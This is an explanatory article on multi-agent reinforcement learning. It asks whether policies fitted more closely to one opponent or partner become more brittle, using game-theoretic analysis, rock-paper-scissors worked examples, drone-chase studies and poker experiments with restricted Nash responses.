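# Are learned multi-agent policies more brittle when they are more strongly fitted to one opponent or partner?

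## What it means for a policy to be focused on one agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and their interests may conflict, align, or partly overlap. How well a policy works then depends on the other agents, so an agent trained with one particular rival or partner may do well with that one and poorly with any other.

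Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, simulated two drones chasing a third through a city. One pursuer flies high and has a wide view. The other flies low, where buildings block its view but it can intercept the evader. The researchers first trained a pair of pursuers against an evader that followed a fixed, non-strategic rule. They then trained a second evader to escape this pair, and a second pair of pursuers to catch the second evader. The first pair won 80% of their games against the rule-following evader and 3% against the trained one. The second pair won 60% against the trained evader but only 10% against the rule-following one, even though the rule-following evader had not been trained to escape them.

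A policy's *target* is the agent that training has fitted it to. *Focus* is how closely a policy's training, or its choice of actions, is fitted to one other agent. *Brittleness* is the performance a policy loses when its target changes or is replaced by another agent, while the game stays the same. The question is whether more focus leads to more brittleness, how much more, and under what conditions. The drone case shows that fitted policies can be brittle, but not whether brittleness increases with focus. Testing that requires varying focus while keeping everything else the same.

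Performance may also drop simply because the new opponent is better than the old one. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, report a drop that this cannot explain. They trained a net-carrying drone against an agile evader that was learning at the same time. In a large simulated arena, the trained pursuer caught this evader in 66.5% of 10,000 episodes, but caught a drone hovering in place only 20.7% of the time. A simple rule that flies straight at the target caught the hovering drone every time. The researchers think the pursuer probably never met a motionless evader in training. It also observes only the other drone's current position and velocity and has no memory, so it cannot tell that a drone at rest will stay at rest. In a much smaller arena, where the walls restricted the evader's movement, a pursuer with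 the same kind of training caught the hovering drone 90.7% of the time.

That explanation, *untrained situations*, is one of three. Brittleness may instead come from an *unavoidable trade-off*, where an agent can only win as much as possible from one opponent's habits by leaving openings that a different opponent could use. Even perfect training would then leave it exposed. Or it may come from *arbitrary conventions*. Partners often have several equally good ways to coordinate, settle on one by chance, and then fail with anyone who settled on another. More varied experience should help with untrained situations, but it cannot remove a trade-off that is part of the game.

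### Learning among other learners

From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest training method this way, with each learner oblivious to the others and treating their behavior as part of its environment. But this environment keeps changing because the other agents are also learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) identifies this as what distinguishes multi-agent learning. A lone learner only needs to converge on one fixed policy, but when other agents are learning too, the best policy depends on their policies and changes when they do.

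This happened several times in Gavin and colleagues' drone chase. The pursuer first learned to catch a clumsy, predictable evader. When the evader learned to fly well, the pursuer's reward collapsed and recovered only after the pursuer found a new strategy.

When the other agents' policies are *frozen*, meaning they no longer learn, the environment stops changing and ordinary single-agent methods can search for a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against those fixed policies. If U(π, σ) is the average reward of policy π against policy σ, a best response to σ is any π that makes U(π, σ) as large as possible. A best response is the natural extreme of focus because its definition depends only on σ. But best responses to the same σ can differ in how brittle they are. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that every policy is a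 best response to a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with equal probability, since all policies average zero against that player. Always playing rock and playing at random are therefore both best responses, but a new opponent can beat constant rock every round and can gain nothing on average against random play.

When each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium policy averages at least the *value of the game* against any opponent. This value is the highest average result that each side can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability.

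No such guarantee holds for partners. Albrecht and colleagues use a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B and receive 10 apiece if their choices match. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, as is both choosing B. If a player from a pair that plays A meets a player from a pair that plays B, both get nothing, even though each pair was in equilibrium.

Much of the research relies on *self-play*, training in which an agent's opponents or partners are copies of itself. To keep a learner from fitting itself to the latest copy, engineers often add older copies. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a scheme for three pursuers and an evader. Each side stores frozen snapshots of its past policies in a growing pool. The learner plays half of its episodes against the newest opponent and half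 against opponents from the pool. The worse it does against a pool opponent, the more often that opponent is drawn. A policy's *training population* is the set of agents it trains with or against, and it is narrowest when it contains a single agent.

### Three senses of focus

"Fitted to one agent" can describe what a policy has met, how hard training has worked on it, or how it behaves.

*Exposure* is narrow when the agent meets only one other agent in training. In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, Tang, Tan and Harada (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot to chase another that was trying to escape. They trained one version against a single escapee and another against a growing set, then tested both on eight escapees that neither had met. The version trained against a single escapee caught them 51% of the time, while the version trained against the growing set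 caught them 98% of the time. The single escapee had relied on a sideways dodge that speed alone could defeat, so its pursuer learned to run fast but not to turn sharply.

*Optimisation* is the training effort put into beating or suiting the target. Two policies trained against the same single opponent can differ in optimisation if one stopped learning early and the other continued until it had found every weakness. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) reports over-fitting to the opponent's behaviour "when trained for very long", which suggests that training duration matters as well as the number of opponents.

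*Dependence* is how closely a finished policy's actions follow what the other agent does. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a pure case, Tit-for-Tat, which is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Almost everything it does depends on the other player, but its rule is fixed and no training has fitted it to anyone. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament against many different strategies.

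The three therefore do not always occur together, in learned policies as well as hand-written strategies. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a simulated field. Each agent had trained with only one partner, but agents from different pairs did almost exactly as well together as the original pairs, presumably because the task requires no coordination and neither agent's policy needs to take account of the other. Joint training can also expose communicating agents to each other without producing the dependence one would expect. *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions a finding that agents which learn together may send informative messages that do not change what the receiver does.

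This makes "more focused" ambiguous, and its senses may even have opposite effects on brittleness. Narrow exposure leaves gaps in an agent's experience. Dependence on the other agent's behavior could make a policy more brittle if it relies on cues that an unfamiliar agent doesn't give or an opponent can fake. It could also make the policy less brittle, because an agent that watches the other's behavior might notice that it faces someone new. An experiment that varies the number of training opponents tests exposure but provides little evidence about agents that watch their opponents closely.

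### Three ways a target can change

When the later pursuers in Kalanther and colleagues' experiment faced the simple evader, the change was a plain *replacement*. An unfamiliar agent took the target's place, and its behaviour had not been shaped by theirs. A *drift* is a change in the target's own habits for reasons unrelated to the learner. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of an electric car on a shared power grid that alters its charging pattern. Drift need not be gradual. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) tests a learning agent against opponents that switch policy after a number of episodes unknown to the learner. The learner needs several episodes to recognise a new policy, so a fast-switching opponent may have switched again by the time the learner has adjusted.

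In *counter-adaptation*, the target changes in order to beat the learner. The evader that Kalanther and colleagues trained against their original pursuers had done this before the test began. The original pursuers lost 96% of their win rate against it, while the later pursuers lost 83% of theirs when their evader was simply replaced. Counter-adaptation would be expected to cause the larger loss, but one example of each is thin evidence. Counter-adaptation can also continue during play, as with the poachers in the survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, who vary their behaviour to make it hard for guards to predict.

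Success against one kind of change does not carry over to another. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) describes a training method in which the agent's simulated opponent can keep improving in response to it. Letting the simulated opponent improve made little difference when the real opponent's policy was fixed, but could be critical when the real opponent kept evolving. A test using only unfamiliar opponents with fixed policies would have missed almost all of this benefit. Partners differ from opponents in that they normally adapt to help, so an adapting partner may repair a mismatch that would remain with an unfamiliar partner whose policy is fixed.

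### Exploitability and cross-play loss

Two numbers recur in the evidence. *Exploitability* measures the worst case in a two-player zero-sum game. It is what a policy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent that counters it best:

exploitability of π = v − min U(π, σ), taken over all opposing policies σ,

where v is the value of the game to the player who uses π. Suppose that a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. Random play has an exploitability of zero. To compute the number, one freezes the policy and finds a best response to it. Lanctot and colleagues use a related quantity, NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best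 response. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. (*Exploitation*, a confusingly similar word, is what a policy wins from a particular opponent beyond the value of the game.)

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against an opponent that has fully adapted to it. Such an opponent may never appear, so a highly exploitable policy can still do well against every stranger it is likely to meet. High exploitability doesn't prove focus either, since a player who has always favoured rock is exploitable without ever having had a target. The relevant evidence is whether exploitability rises as focus rises. In large games, nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train an attacker instead. The damage it does is only a lower bound, because a better attacker might do more. Exploitability means little for partners, since the worst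 possible partner is a saboteur.

*Cross-play loss* suits partners better. Cross-play means testing agents with partners or opponents from separate training runs. Lanctot and colleagues repeat the same training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance events of a run. They then let every first player play with every second player and average the total reward of each pairing. If D is the mean for agents that trained together and O the mean for agents that trained apart, then

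cross-play loss = (D − O) / D.

In one of their games, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34%. In the coordination game above, suppose half of a large number of training runs settle on A and half on B. Agents trained together always match, so D is 10 per agent. Agents from different runs match half the time, so O is 5 and the loss is 50%. NashConv is zero for each of the original pairs, because neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The loss can be even larger in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that policies from self-play can score almost perfectly together and fail to win a single point with policies from other runs.

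The agents paired in such a test share an algorithm, a training regime and a reward, so a human or a program from another laboratory may be far less familiar to the policy. None of the agents is trained to exploit the policy being tested, so a policy with no cross-play loss may still be easy to exploit. The mean loss can hide a few disastrous pairings among many good ones, and it can be low because the agents never learned to work together even with their training partners. Lanctot and colleagues state the formula for symmetric two-player games with rewards that are never negative. It fails in a zero-sum game, because the two players' rewards cancel in every pairing and D is always zero. Experiments with rivals have to track one side's score alone, as Kalanther and colleagues did with their pursuers, and check separately whether the new opponent was harder to beat.

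## What game theory predicts

Game theory gives the exact result when training finds the optimal policy for its task. Each of the three explanations then yields a prediction that experiments can test.

### The price of exploiting one opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, the policies with zero exploitability are exactly the equilibrium policies. A policy that wins more against its target opponent than any equilibrium policy would must therefore be exploitable. The size of this trade-off depends on the game and the target. There is no trade-off if some equilibrium policy is a best response to the target.

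McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed capping the price in advance. They were concerned with agents that build an *opponent model*, an estimate of how another agent behaves, and then play a best response to it. The model may be wrong, and an opponent that can predict the agent's reply can beat it. They call a policy π *ε-safe* if

U(π, σ) ≥ v − ε for every opposing policy σ,

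which means that its exploitability is at most ε. An *ε-safe best response* is the policy that scores highest against the model among all ε-safe policies. At ε = 0 the agent can choose only among equilibrium policies. When ε is large enough to admit every policy, the choice becomes an ordinary best response. If the model turns out to be wrong, the agent still averages no more than ε below the value of the game.

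A larger ε allows more policies and excludes none, so the best available *gain* from exploiting the model never falls. But each further unit of allowed exploitability adds the same amount of gain as the last, or less. This is because an agent that tosses a coin before each game to choose between two policies gets the average of their gains, and its exploitability is at most the average of theirs. The curve of best gain against exploitability therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. If this trade-off is what makes policies brittle, giving up a little gain should often remove a lot of exploitability. In one small poker game, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found a response that kept 46% of the largest possible gain against one opponent with only 6% of the exploitability.

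McCracken and Bowling's method was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, by Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, avoids this problem by changing the game. The opponent must follow a model m with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent's half of an equilibrium in this modified game is a *restricted Nash response* to m. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, by Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), describes the modified game as two copies of the original, one of which is chosen at random, with only the opponent learning which. The response is an equilibrium policy at p = 0 and a best response to m at p = 1, so p controls how closely the response is fitted to m.

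Write g(π) for the gain of π against m and e(π) for its exploitability. An opponent that is free to do its worst holds the agent to v − e(π), so the restricted Nash response is the policy that maximises

p × g(π) − (1 − p) × e(π).

Johanson and colleagues proved that for any p above zero, every restricted Nash response π to m is also an ε-safe best response to m, where ε is π's exploitability. The free opponent cannot affect play when the model is in force, so it minimizes π's payoff in the remaining cases, which is then v − ε. Any other ε-safe policy would earn at least v − ε against the same opponent. If that policy also did better than π against m, it would do better in the modified game overall, so π would not be an equilibrium strategy.

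The expression above also settles, for this ideal case, whether more focus brings more brittleness. Let π be the response at p and π′ the response at some larger p′. Dividing by p shows that π maximises g − λe, where λ = (1 − p)/p. Likewise π′ maximises g − λ′e, where λ′ is smaller than λ. Hence

g(π) − λe(π) ≥ g(π′) − λe(π′)

g(π′) − λ′e(π′) ≥ g(π) − λ′e(π).

If we add the two inequalities and cancel the gains, we get (λ − λ′)(e(π′) − e(π)) ≥ 0, so e(π′) ≥ e(π). Exploitability therefore never falls as p rises, though it may stay the same.

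### Rock-paper-scissors worked through

Take a model that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against it, rock averages 0, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, q and s, its gain is

g = (q − s)/4.

An opponent who knows these probabilities can win q − r per round by always playing scissors, r − s by always playing paper, or s − q by always playing rock. The exploitability e is the largest of these three values.

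If the agent accepts an exploitability of ε, neither q − r nor r − s may exceed ε. Their sum, q − s, is therefore at most 2ε, and the gain is at most ε/2. The agent can reach that limit by starting from uniform play and moving a probability of ε from scissors to paper, until the probability of scissors reaches zero at ε = 1/3. Beyond that point it can only move probability from rock to paper, so the gain becomes (1 + ε)/8 and increases by an eighth of a unit per unit of exploitability, compared with half a unit before.

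The restricted Nash response weights gain by p and exploitability by 1 − p. The first stretch is worth taking if p/2 exceeds 1 − p, which means p must be above 2/3. The second requires p/8 to exceed 1 − p, so p must be above 8/9.

| Probability p that the opponent follows the model | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
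| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Below 2/3, the free opponent can avoid rock often enough to offset the model's excess of it, so the agent faces a uniform mixture overall and has nothing to exploit. Above 2/3, the model's rock plays alone make up more than a third of all plays, so the free opponent cannot make the overall mixture uniform.

Exploitability thus rises in two jumps. An experiment that raised focus in small steps might show no change for most of the range and then a sudden collapse. Some ε-safe best responses lie between the rows, but they are restricted Nash responses only when focus is exactly 2/3 or 8/9, where several policies tie.

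A simpler compromise is to toss a weighted coin, playing the best response on heads and the equilibrium on tails. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, use this as a baseline and note that it trades gain for exploitability only linearly. Here, playing paper a third of the time and uniformly otherwise has an exploitability of 1/3 and a gain of 1/12, half of what the restricted Nash response earns at the same exploitability. The mixture still plays scissors, the worst move against this model, in two rounds out of nine, while the restricted response never does. An opponent who always plays paper can therefore exploit the restricted response, but no more than one who always plays scissors can, so its exploitability is still 1/3.

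Playing a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium opponent would also fail. Every move has an average payoff of zero against uniform play, so any weight on the model makes pure paper the best response, with an exploitability of 1. The opponent in the restricted game is more dangerous than an equilibrium player because it adjusts as the agent shifts towards exploiting the model.

The loss also depends on how the opponent changes. If the rock-lover counter-adapts, pure paper goes from winning 1/4 a round to losing 1, while the middle response goes from winning 1/6 to losing 1/3. If the rock-lover is instead replaced by a stranger who is equally likely to favour rock, paper or scissors, both responses average zero, because such strangers play uniformly on average. The agent loses its gain but does no worse than an equilibrium player. So if the trade-off explains brittleness,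 the large losses should come from opponents that have adapted to the policy. A focused policy that does far worse than equilibrium against strangers in general probably has some other problem.

### Situations the target never produces

A policy has to specify an action for every situation, but its score with a given opponent or partner depends only on the situations that arise when the two play together. In other situations, the reward gives no information about which action is better.

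A best response can be exploitable even when a safe policy would earn the same reward against the target, so there is not always a trade-off. Suppose an opponent moves left or right, and the agent sees the move before answering left or right. If the answer doesn't match the move, the agent loses a point to the opponent; otherwise neither scores. The value of the game is zero. If the target always moves left, any policy that answers left with left is a best response, whatever it would do after a move to the right. Its exploitability is 0 if it would answer right with right, and 1 if it would answer right with left. Either way, it scores 0 against the target.

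Unlike the trade-off, this predicts that failures should occur in situations that the target never led to, and that broader exposure should reduce them without lowering the score against the original target. Longer training against the same target should not help. The theory cannot predict how bad the failures will be, because a neural network's action in an unfamiliar situation is a by-product of what it learned in other situations and may turn out well or badly.

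Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied learning from a fixed record of past play in games that move through a series of states. They proved that a record covering only the play of an equilibrium pair isn't enough to learn an equilibrium. The record must also cover what happens when either player departs from the equilibrium while the other keeps to it, because otherwise the learner cannot tell whether an opponent could profit from departing. A lone agent, by contrast, can learn an optimal policy from a record that covers only the situations that policy leads to. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) adopts the same condition and draws the same contrast with single-agent learning.

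An agent that trains live against a frozen target gets half of this experience, because it tries its own departures but the target never tries any. The theorem covers recorded data, so it applies to live training only by analogy, though live training leaves the same kind of gap.

Opponent models are also unreliable in situations where the opponent was never observed. Johanson and Bowling modeled a poker program from games it had played against itself. In situations the program never reached, their model assumed it would match the opponent's bet. Restricted Nash responses built on this model were of no use against the real program. They then used the same number of games against a player that never folded and otherwise called and raised at random. Responses built on these games worked much better, because the random player led the program into more situations.

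### Equally good conventions

Partners can be brittle even if they have encountered every situation and nobody wants to exploit them. Suppose one player sees a colour, red or blue with equal chance, and lights one of two lamps. The other player sees only the lamp and guesses the colour. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. They can agree that the left lamp means red and the right lamp means blue, or the reverse. Either code is a convention that works only if both players follow it.

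If one pair settles on the first code in training and another settles on the second, each scores a perfect 1 in every round. If the pairs then swap receivers, both new pairs score 0 in every round, because each receiver reads the lamp by its own code and names the wrong colour. A receiver that ignored the lamp and always said "red" would score 1/2 with either sender. Each receiver's dependence on its partner makes perfect scores possible in this game, but it also makes the swapped pairs do worse than guessing.

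The loss grows with the number of conventions. With n equally likely colours and n lamps, there are n × (n − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes. If every training run settles on one of them at random, a sender and a receiver from different runs agree on one colour on average, so they are right 1/n of the time. The cross-play loss is then 1 − 1/n, which is 50% with two colours, 67% with three and 90% with ten.

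More training won't reduce this loss, since each pair already plays perfectly. Training with more partners may not reduce it much either. In the two-colour game, each answer to a given lamp is right with one sender and wrong with the other, so a receiver that cannot tell the senders apart averages 1/2 across the two whatever it answers. A receiver with memory could learn the sender's code after seeing the right answer in a single round. If conventions explain brittleness between partners, cross-play loss should appear between fully trained pairs, and it should shrink when something outside the pair selects one convention for every run or when agents can work out each other's convention as they play.

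### Why the guarantees stop at two opposed players

Swapping partners between equilibria cannot cause this kind of failure in a two-player zero-sum game. Johanson and colleagues note that if two pairs of policies are both equilibria, swapping partners produces two more equilibria with the same value.

A *maximin* policy makes its worst-case payoff as high as possible. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium* that in two-player zero-sum games the maximin policies are exactly the equilibrium policies, but that the two can differ when interests only partly conflict or when there are more players. Ganzfried's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. There is an equilibrium in which the first driver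 swerves and the second goes straight, and another in which they do the reverse. A driver who learned to go straight with a partner who always swerved may meet someone who learned the same thing, and then both get −10.

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both drivers swerve 90% of the time and average −0.1 each. Against a driver who always goes straight, the same policy averages −1.9. Always swerving would guarantee at least −1, but it would never win. Ganzfried suggests a compromise, which is to assume that the other player minimizes one's payoff with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. In Chicken, this means swerving 90% of the time if that probability is below 10%, and always swerving if it is higher.

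The guarantee fails with a third player, even if the game remains zero-sum. Suppose that three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who is alone in their choice pays 1 to each of the others. All choosing heads and all choosing tails are both equilibria, and each gives everyone 0. If a player from a tails group joins two from a heads group, the newcomer loses 2 in every round, even though the other two are not trying to exploit anyone. Choosing at random is the safest policy, but it still loses an average of 1 per round if the other two always match. Conventions can therefore make agents brittle among competitors too, and an agent's equilibrium score no longer shows what it can guarantee itself.

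### When focus should cost nothing

Theory also predicts that fitting a policy to one agent does no harm in some games. The simplest case is a game with a *dominant strategy*, which does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other agents do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns a higher reward than cooperating, so training against any opponent should produce the same policy. The agent's reward will still fall if a defector replaces a cooperator, but no other policy would have done better. This is a reason to compare a policy's score with that of the best response to its new opponent, as well as with its own earlier score.

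In tasks with little interaction, a best response also stays close to optimal when the other agent changes. If replacing the opponent or partner σ with σ′ changes the reward of every policy by at most d, then a best response to σ loses at most d and any other policy gains at most d. The old best response is therefore within 2d of the best possible response to σ′. The apple collectors that Lanctot and colleagues trained in separate pairs fit this case, since swapping their partners made almost no difference.

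In a repeated zero-sum game, an opponent's earlier mistakes can also make exploitation safe. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, recount how Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that an agent could not exploit opponents without risking the value of the game, then disproved this in 2015. Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods rely on *gifts*, which an opponent gives by playing in a way that loses value against one of the agent's equilibrium policies. The agent keeps a running total of these gifts and exploits the opponent only as far as the total would cover the worst possible loss.

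Suppose that an opponent at rock-paper-scissors may also pass, which loses a point to any move. If the opponent passes once against uniform play, the agent gains a point that it can risk later. It can risk the point on one round of pure paper, which gains 1/4 against the rock-lover, or on at least three rounds of the middle response, which gains 1/6 per round. Without the option to pass, the agent never receives such a gift, even from the rock-lover, because uniform play is the only equilibrium policy and averages zero against every opponent.

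In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent can start exploiting an opponent only if it accepts a small risk before it has won anything. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm allows this by adjusting ε after each round. It adds whatever the agent's policy won or lost relative to the value of the game, plus an allowance that shrinks over time. For rock-paper-scissors they set the allowance to 1/t in round t, which limits the total expected loss over 1,000 rounds to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5 points. They added the algorithm to each of 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition in turn. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher in total and none scored significantly lower. The weaker programs, which most often misjudged their opponents, improved the most.

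Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best of Both Worlds* that the total risk need not grow with the length of the match. Their agent begins close to equilibrium play and gives a small weight to a policy it learns during the match. In the first phase it can fall at most 1 unit behind equilibrium play. It doubles the weight only after getting at least 1 unit ahead, and then risks at most 2. After winning at least 2 more it risks at most 4, and so on, so its expected total is never more than 1 unit behind. Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, its winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors this works even if the agent sees only its own result each round. The guarantee is most useful in long matches, because the agent's shortfall against the best fixed counter-strategy can grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

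This narrows the trade-off. A frozen policy that exploits its target remains exploitable, whereas an agent that keeps learning can return to equilibrium play when the opponent changes. The learning agent is still exploitable in any round in which it leaves equilibrium, but it can limit its total losses over the match.

These methods usually start from an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for the largest games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety by comparison with the worst-case performance of the agent's initial approximate policy. Li and Huang compute the exploitability of each new policy before the agent uses it and reject any that exceeds a fixed limit. A mistaken opponent model can then reduce the agent's gain but cannot push its exploitability above the limit. This check requires an exact best response, so it works only in games small enough to search completely.

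## Exact measurements in poker

Poker suits the question well because researchers can control how strongly a policy is fitted to one opponent and calculate its exploitability. With restricted Nash responses, they can raise p, the weight on the opponent model, from 0 (equilibrium play) to 1 (a best response to that model) while keeping the game and the opponent the same.

Theory shows that exploitability cannot fall as p rises. The poker experiments measure two things the theory does not show: how fast exploitability grows in a real game, and how a focused policy fares against ordinary opponents that have not adapted to it. Most of the policies come from direct calculation rather than trial and error, so stopping training too early cannot explain their losses.

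### Best responses to seven programs

The main test game is heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Each of two players receives two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet fixed amounts in four rounds. Researchers report results in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the bet used in the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. Because luck plays a large part, a player who is 10 millibets per hand better than another needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

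The game has about 917 million billion states, which was too many to compute an exact best response when Johanson and colleagues studied it in 2007. They worked in an *abstraction*, a smaller game with 6.45 billion states that treats hands of similar strength as the same. To build a *frequentist best response*, they first watched the target play about five million hands against a random player that never folds. They modelled the target by counting how often it chose each action in each situation of the abstraction, and assumed it would call in situations where they had never seen it act. They then calculated a best response to this model within the abstraction and played it in the full game.

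They did this for seven programs. Five were attempts at equilibrium play: PsOpti4, its weaker successor PsOpti6, and three closely related programs called S1239, S1399 and S2298. The other two, A60 and A80, were failed attempts at exploitative play and had large weaknesses. Each response played against all seven programs and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program from the same abstraction.

The response to A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand from A60 but lost to every other program, by 305 to 701. CFR5 won 93 from A60 and lost to none of the seven programs. A60 was so weak that a well-fitted opponent could win more from it than from a player who folded every hand, yet the responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

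The table shows each response's winnings against its target and its mean result against the seven programs it was not built for, including CFR5. The last two columns give the same figures for restricted responses to the same targets.

| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, against the others | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
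| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |

In 20 of the 21 pairs of best responses, the one that won more from its target did worse against the other programs. The exception is the pair trained against PsOpti4 and PsOpti6. Each best response was averaged over a slightly different group of seven opponents, because its own target was left out, but this has little effect on the comparison. CFR5 would average between 46 and 62 millibets against any of these groups, if a match against itself counts as zero. Every best response therefore did worse against unfamiliar programs than equilibrium play would have done, by between 63 and 523 millibets.

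This is still weak evidence that focus causes brittleness, because all seven policies are full best responses and so do not differ in focus. They differ in how exploitable their targets are, and a best response wins more from a weak program than from a strong one even if the two responses are equally focused. The sample is also small, and the programs are not independent. For each response to one of the three S programs, the opponents it was not fitted to included two close relatives of its target, which raised its average.

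The relation also fails when the measure is exploitability. Li and Huang calculated full best responses to several opponents in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and a one-chip ante. The response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips per hand. Many actions are almost equally good against such an opponent, and a best response always picks the best one, even if its advantage is slight. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if an opponent plays rock even slightly too often, the best response is to always play paper.

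The S programs also show how much less a best response wins when its target changes slightly. S1239 and S1399 were computed with the same method and abstraction and differ only in how long the calculation ran. The best response to S1239 won 106 millibets per hand against it, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239, so nearly a third of the win depended on details that a slightly longer or shorter calculation would have changed.

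### Varying focus with the target fixed

Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each restricted response in the table so that the response's exploitability within the abstraction was about 100 millibets per hand. Comparing the two responses to the same target controls for how weak that target is. In all seven cases, the less focused response did better against the other programs, by about 60 to 480 millibets per hand, and won on average against them.

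The restricted responses won about as much as the full best responses against the three S programs, but 38% less against PsOpti4, 29% less against PsOpti6, and nearly three-quarters less against A60 and A80. The restricted response to A60 still won six times as much from it as CFR5 did. The restricted responses also did better than the full ones when the opponent changed slightly. For example, the restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the response built for S1239.

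This is much better evidence that focus makes a policy brittle, but it does not identify the cause. Lowering p makes the agent give up some of its gain in return for safety, as in an unavoidable trade-off. It also makes the agent prepare for a free opponent in situations that the target never produces. In those situations, a full best response relies on the guess that the target would call. Either change could improve results against unfamiliar opponents.

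The heavy losses to unfamiliar opponents don't rule out a trade-off either. In rock-paper-scissors, a random player gains nothing on average against a policy fitted to one opponent. In poker, though, sound play wins from many mistakes without adapting to them. If a target folds too often, the best response to it is to bluff a lot, and an opponent who calls at an ordinary rate will profit from that.

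For PsOpti4 and A80, the researchers also plotted how much the response won against the model and how exploitable it was for many values of p, with both measured in the abstraction. The curves climb steeply and then flatten. At p = 1, the full best response, both responses were exploitable for thousands of millibets per hand, several times what a player loses by always folding, although PsOpti4 was a strong program and A80 a weak one. Lowering p from 1 removed much of this exploitability and reduced the gain only slightly.

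A formula helps explain why the largest exploitability appears near p = 1. A restricted response maximises p × g − (1 − p) × e, where g is its gain against the model and e its exploitability. An equilibrium policy scores at least zero on this measure, so the restricted response must too. Hence

e ≤ g × p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.5, exploitability cannot exceed the gain. At p = 0.9 the limit is nine times the gain, and at p = 0.99 it is 99 times. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) proves a version of this limit with extra terms for approximation errors. In the paper's tests on Leduc hold'em, exploitability was far below the limit, and at p = 0.5 it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. Some responses gained more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy best suited to the opponent, with exploitability still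 close to zero.

Leduc is small enough to compute exact best responses, which is why *StratFormer* (2026) and *AlphaExploitem* (2026) also use it to test learned agents. Li and Huang used it to measure how exploitable an agent becomes when it must estimate its opponent's habits during play. With p fixed at 0.3, the agent gained an average of 0.122 chips per hand over six opponents, and its most exploitable policy had an exploitability of 0.062. At p = 0.5 the figures were 0.155 and 0.143, and at p = 0.7 they were 0.235 and 0.248. From p = 0.3 to p = 0.7, the gain roughly doubled while the worst exploitability quadrupled.

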